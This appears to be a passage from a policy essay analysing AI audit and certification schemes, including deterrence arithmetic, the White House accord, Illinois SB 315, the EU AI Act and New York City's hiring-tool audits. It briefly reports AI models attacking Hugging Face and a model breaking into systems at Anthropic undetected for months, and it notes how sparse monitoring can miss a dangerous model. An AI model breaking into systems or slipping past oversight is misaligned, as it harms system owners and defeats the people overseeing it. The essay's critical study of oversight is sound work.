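With full protection, the test has to be ten times as strict. If the false-pass rate stayed at 5%, an unsafe developer's expected return from applying would change from a $5 million loss to a $40 million gain. The developer would also have less reason to make its system safe after certification. Limited protection avoids most of this problem, but it gives safe developers little extra reason to apply.

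A certificate can also protect its holder from lawsuits even when no one offered that protection as an incentive. Depp, in *Certified Uncertain*, points to US cases on drugs and medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from challenging its approved design and labelling under state law. Patients harmed by a drug with an inadequate warning could sue the maker of the brand-name version but not the maker of the generic one, because federal law stopped generic makers from changing their labels. Depp wants Congress to avoid making compliance with a federal AI evaluation an automatic defence. A certification law should therefore state how certification affects lawsuits, because the certifier needs to know this to decide how strict its test should be.

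### The case against approval regimes

In an approval regime, a developer may not release a system until a regulator agrees. Critics object first that the regime refuses or delays safe systems. Suppose 95 of 100 systems are safe and the regulator uses the same test as before. It blocks four of the five unsafe systems but also refuses nine or ten safe ones. If each system is useful for two years and approval takes three months, the 85 or so safe systems that pass lose an eighth of their benefits, which is equivalent to refusing nearly 11 more safe systems. The regime does more good than harm only if an unsafe system does at least five times as much harm as a safe one does good.

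An unsafe system that gives poor shopping advice would not meet that condition, but one that could help start an epidemic would easily meet it. How common unsafe systems are also matters. If 60 in 100 systems were unsafe, the regime would be worthwhile even if each unsafe system did only about a fifth as much harm as a safe one did good. Much of the disagreement about approval is over how common unsafe systems are and how much harm they do relative to the good that safe ones do, and nobody knows either number well.

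Depp's main objection is that no finite test can show how a changing system will behave with every user and tool. He cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on site and about $400,000 of donated computing credits, yet reached only preliminary conclusions. Depp argues that people learn about safety largely by using systems and trying rival designs, so a regulator that fixes the requirements too early would prevent some of that learning. He also fears that users will mistake approval for a guarantee. His arguments are a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to let developers release systems that have failed.

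Approval can also protect large companies from competition. It shuts out small developers that can't afford the entry cost and gives established ones a reason to lobby for expensive requirements. Depp cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Finally, developers may avoid the regulator altogether by moving abroad or by using a system only internally. Moving helps little if the law applies to anyone who sells in the country. A rule that covers only public release would not stop a company from using an unsafe model to write its code or run its research, and delays in approval would make internal use more attractive. Regulators could require approval before internal use or even before training, but they would then need auditors inside the company and would have to make decisions with less information about the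 system.

### The developers that voluntary schemes miss

Supporters of compulsory audits reply that voluntary schemes miss the developers that matter most. A careful developer may welcome an audit, but a reckless one can decline it and lose few customers if the danger is to third parties. A strict voluntary certifier may also attract too few members to have much effect, as BBBOnLine did.

Depp would rely on continuous testing by developers and on existing law to deal with fraud and negligence. He takes the idea from drug manufacturing, where companies build quality into the process and keep checking it after production begins. But he acknowledges that US manufacturing rules set a legally enforceable minimum. Manufacturers must validate their processes, though they can choose their methods.

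The government could take a similar approach to AI by requiring audits and publishing the results without making release depend on a pass. Bad developers could no longer pass for good ones that hadn't been tested, and developers could release safe systems without waiting for permission. A certificate would be worth only the extra sales it brought. Dranove and Jin report that compulsory disclosure can be wasteful when cost is the only reason companies don't disclose voluntarily. They also warn that companies may improve what the report measures and neglect the rest.

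Publishing audit results would do little when the harm falls on third parties, because a developer could publish terrible results and keep its customers. The regulator would then need the power to fine the developer or block the release.

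## AI certification and audit schemes in force or proposed in 2026

In 2026 several US states and the federal government began to require or encourage outside audits of AI developers. The European Union already had its own rules, and New York City had required audits of hiring software since 2023. In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody has defined a passing result. The schemes differ more in who has to take part and what happens after a bad result or a change to the system.

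### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is his administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

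1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

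The auditor's job is to check the company's controls, not whether its models are safe. Suppose one control is a monitor that reviews 1% of what the models do inside the company. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch a dangerous model.

The accord also leaves open who counts as independent. Each company must work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), which gives most of the wording. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define what independence requires, who is qualified, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. A few weeks of testing a model's outputs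 and a year of auditing inside the company would both fulfil the commitment, although they belong at different AI Assurance Levels.

Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring her firm business. A second auditor, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, has a similar interest. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both are still right about the gap, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the rules they want would not be enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors.

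The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
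| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date is set for the audit to start or finish. The January standards are internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

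Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October his task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes. The threat is therefore political, though a company that wants government contracts or favourable rules may still take it seriously.

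Outsiders can learn little about a company's safety from its signing of the accord to self-police AI development. Signing is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, and there is no test to fail, so both have the same reason to sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. For the same reason, customers can't conclude much from the absence of Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models.

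The accord could still matter if it leads to stricter rules. Its signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Critics would rather start with laws and regulations. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

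### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone further than any other US state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audits become compulsory on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden adds that the state passed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

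Illinois SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to update it every year. California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois adds a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

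The revenue threshold spares small developers the cost of an audit, and revenue is hard to fake. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and almost no revenue could train a frontier model without needing an audit.

The Illinois bill sets more detailed rules for audits than the accord does. Its summary, in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, includes rules on what auditors may see, how long developers must keep the results, and what they must publish. Lawmakers also amended the bill to clarify who is qualified to audit, what an audit should cover and how to protect trade secrets, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Covered developers pay the state fees that help fund the act's administration, but they still hire their own auditors, so the main conflict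 of interest remains.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, and the act gives private citizens no new right to sue. If an annual audit has a 60% chance of detecting that a developer has cut its safety work, a $3 million fine deters only cuts that save less than $1.8 million a year. In an earlier example, a cut saved $50 million, and deterring it took a fine of about $83 million even with an audit in every period.

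A developer might even consider skipping the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit of a frontier developer would cost $1 million or more, at least as much as the largest fine for a first violation. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies from skipping it, and the attorney general might find several violations at once. But the fines alone give companies little reason to pay for a thorough audit when a superficial one would satisfy the law.

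A developer must publish its own transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For large developers, the report must summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part in them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but it could truthfully state that none did. A model released the day after an annual audit might therefore be in use for a year before an outsider had to look at how the company managed its risks.

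The act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. This could reveal problems between audits, but only the ones the developer notices. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models, and a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have led it to discover the break-in sooner.

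### California, Virginia and Connecticut

California, Virginia and Connecticut are considering or trying out independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers.

Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. An essay published in August 2026 described the bill as failed, but in October the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* listed it among the year's new laws. The later account is more likely to be current, because California's legislature votes on many bills in the last days of August and the governor decides on them in September. The Transparency Coalition also testified at hearings on California's bills, so it knows them well, though it is not a neutral observer.

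The two accounts may partly describe different versions of SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, the kind of benefit that attracts unsafe developers most. The Transparency Coalition describes a much more modest version, which asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for IVOs.

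A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. The registry would make it easier to identify auditors and exclude firms that break the rules, but it would not measure how accurate registered auditors are. The state could test their accuracy by giving them all the same model with planted faults and publishing how many each one found.

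Virginia's HB 797 requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how to license IVOs and recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027. Until they pass it, developers have no obligations under the scheme, and auditors cannot get a licence.

Connecticut's approach is a pilot, a sensible way to start when nobody knows how accurate the auditors are. If only careful developers volunteer, nearly all will pass, and the state will not learn whether its IVOs can recognise an unsafe system. A pilot would be more informative if it included some systems that the organisers already knew to be unsafe and recorded the developers that withdrew as well as those that finished.

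### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress had not passed the bill by December 4, 2026.

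The power to block a release would make failure far more expensive than it is under the accord or in Illinois. The cost of an evaluation can't deter a developer with a $5 billion release at stake from submitting a dangerous system, so the regulator would need very accurate tests. It would also have to define "dangerous". Without a binding standard, safe developers could struggle to predict whether they would be allowed to release, and the regulator might apply a looser standard to a politically connected company.

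### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, to check that it meets the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets providers do this assessment themselves, without any outside review.

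Some systems must be checked by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose. These include biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied official technical standards, and many AI products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside check under other laws. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, but the act makes it harder to shop around for approval. An applicant must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about the approvals they refuse, suspend or withdraw. No other scheme described here has a clear record of failed attempts.

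The act also has the most definite rule on updates, requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial. This exemption is practical for a medical scanner that adjusts to each hospital's images, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer often can't predict what further training will change.

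These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards were not ready.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner, on August 2, 2025. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the rules took effect into compliance.

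A developer can show that it complies by following the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory writes its own safety framework, which sets the level of risk it considers acceptable, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A signatory can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception could matter a lot while only a handful of organisations can do this work.

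Meta declined to sign the voluntary code in July 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the act by some means. Developers can avoid the White House accord's rules, by contrast, by staying out of it. Those that refuse to sign the code may also get more questions from the AI Office.

Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million, about a hundred times the maximum for a repeated violation in Illinois. With a 60% chance of detection, a fine of that size would deter cuts in safety that saved up to €180 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

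### How New York City's bias audits worked

Few AI audit laws have been in force long enough to study their effects. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have the tools audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

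The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

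In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

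Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers that got a bad result also had an obvious reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them, or to stop using the tool. Unravelling didn't push them to publish, because so many employers had an innocent explanation for their silence.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but job applicants rarely know what software rejected them. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

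If all 17 violations were real, the department detected about 6% of the violations among the companies it reviewed. To deter violations at that detection rate, a fine would have to be about 17 times what an employer gained by breaking the law. The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but they are little deterrent to an employer that never expects to be caught.

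For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners to find out what was going wrong. Some auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that made the tools. There was also wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, because the law didn't define this clearly. The White House accord has left that question open too. The interviews can't show how common each problem was.

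Audits could work better or worse for frontier AI than for hiring software. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can check whether each has filed a report. But nothing about catastrophic risk is as easy to measure as an impact ratio, which is simple arithmetic once the auditor has the data.

### The schemes compared

The table compares the schemes whose rules are definite enough to assess. The column on high-risk systems covers only those that need a notified body.

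| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU high-risk systems | EU models with systemic risk | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must apply | Nobody, but six companies have agreed to | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of certain products and biometric systems | Developers above a risk threshold | Employers using automated hiring tools |
| What the assessor tests | Whether the company's controls work | Compliance with the act, including the safety framework | Compliance with the act's requirements | The model's risks and the developer's safeguards | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
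| Who picks and pays the assessor | The company | The developer | The provider, usually from an approved list | The developer | The employer or the tool's maker |
| What a pass is worth | Reputation | Avoiding fines | Permission to sell in the EU | Evidence of compliance | Permission to use the tool, whatever the result |
| What a failure costs | No set penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No sale until the provider fixes the problem | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal | Nothing for a bad ratio, and fines for having no audit |
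| Whether anyone records failed attempts | No rule | Developers must keep audit results and publish some | Yes, notified bodies share refusals | The AI Office receives reports on models | Employers publish only the latest results |
| What happens after an update | No rule | The developer publishes a report, and an auditor returns within the year | A new assessment if the change is substantial | The developer updates its report | Nothing until the next annual audit |

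The row on failed attempts understates the problem because even the EU's system records only formal applications. None of these schemes would reveal a developer's private practice attempts.

### Self-selection or detection

The White House accord relies on self-selection, because companies choose whether to join. To deter unsafe developers from joining, it would need an audit they were likely to fail and a penalty for failing, but so far it has neither.

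Private certificates also rely on self-selection, but they can include real tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the main US accounting body, and the company AIUC that combines two existing products. A developer of AI agents can have a SOC 2 examination, which reviews an organisation's controls over matters such as data security, alongside AIUC-1 certification, which involves technical tests of the agent every quarter. Business customers may pay more for a certified agent because they would suffer if it leaked their data, but they have less reason to pay for evidence that it wouldn't help a stranger build a weapon.

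Illinois, New York City and the EU make participation compulsory. Unsafe developers can't decline, so these schemes depend on someone finding the faults. In New York City, however, employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, which made the scheme nearly voluntary. Illinois's revenue threshold leaves less room for this. The EU's computing threshold is less firm, because developers estimate their own computing use and more efficient training may keep dangerous models below the threshold.

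Effective detection in Illinois and the EU will depend largely on the assessors. Developers choose them in both places, and neither scheme pays them from a pooled fund or makes an insurer bear the cost of their mistakes. The EU limits shopping around among notified bodies but not among outside evaluators of general-purpose models, even though those models pose the larger risks.

### Missing pass standards

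These schemes mostly let frontier AI developers set their own requirements. The accord's signatories will write their own minimum standards, Illinois has each developer write its own framework, and signatories to the EU's code decide how much risk is acceptable. California's working groups have not yet written their requirements.

This can penalise the more careful developer. Suppose two companies have equally safe models, which each help with a dangerous request once in 5,000 attempts. The first company's framework promises a rate below 1 in 1,000, and the second's promises one below 1 in 10,000. The first company passes its audit and the second fails. The second company can then cut its model's failure rate by more than half or, much more cheaply, lower its promise at the next annual update. Over a few years, audits of this kind could push every developer towards promises it was sure to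 keep.

Auditing a company against its own promises can still catch it breaking them, and published frameworks let outsiders compare what companies have promised. But an auditor's report that a company followed its framework shouldn't count as a safety certificate unless the framework is strict enough, and these schemes don't require the auditor to judge whether it is.

Governments have reasons for not setting a standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. A numerical standard chosen now might be wrong, and developers would soon learn to train systems to meet it.

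A regulator could begin with requirements that are easier to verify. It could make every developer test for the same dangers, report failure rates in the same form, and have an outside team repeat a sample of the tests on the version on sale. It could also forbid developers to weaken a promise without publicly explaining why. These rules would not settle how safe a model has to be, but a developer could no longer make it easier to pass by quietly promising less.
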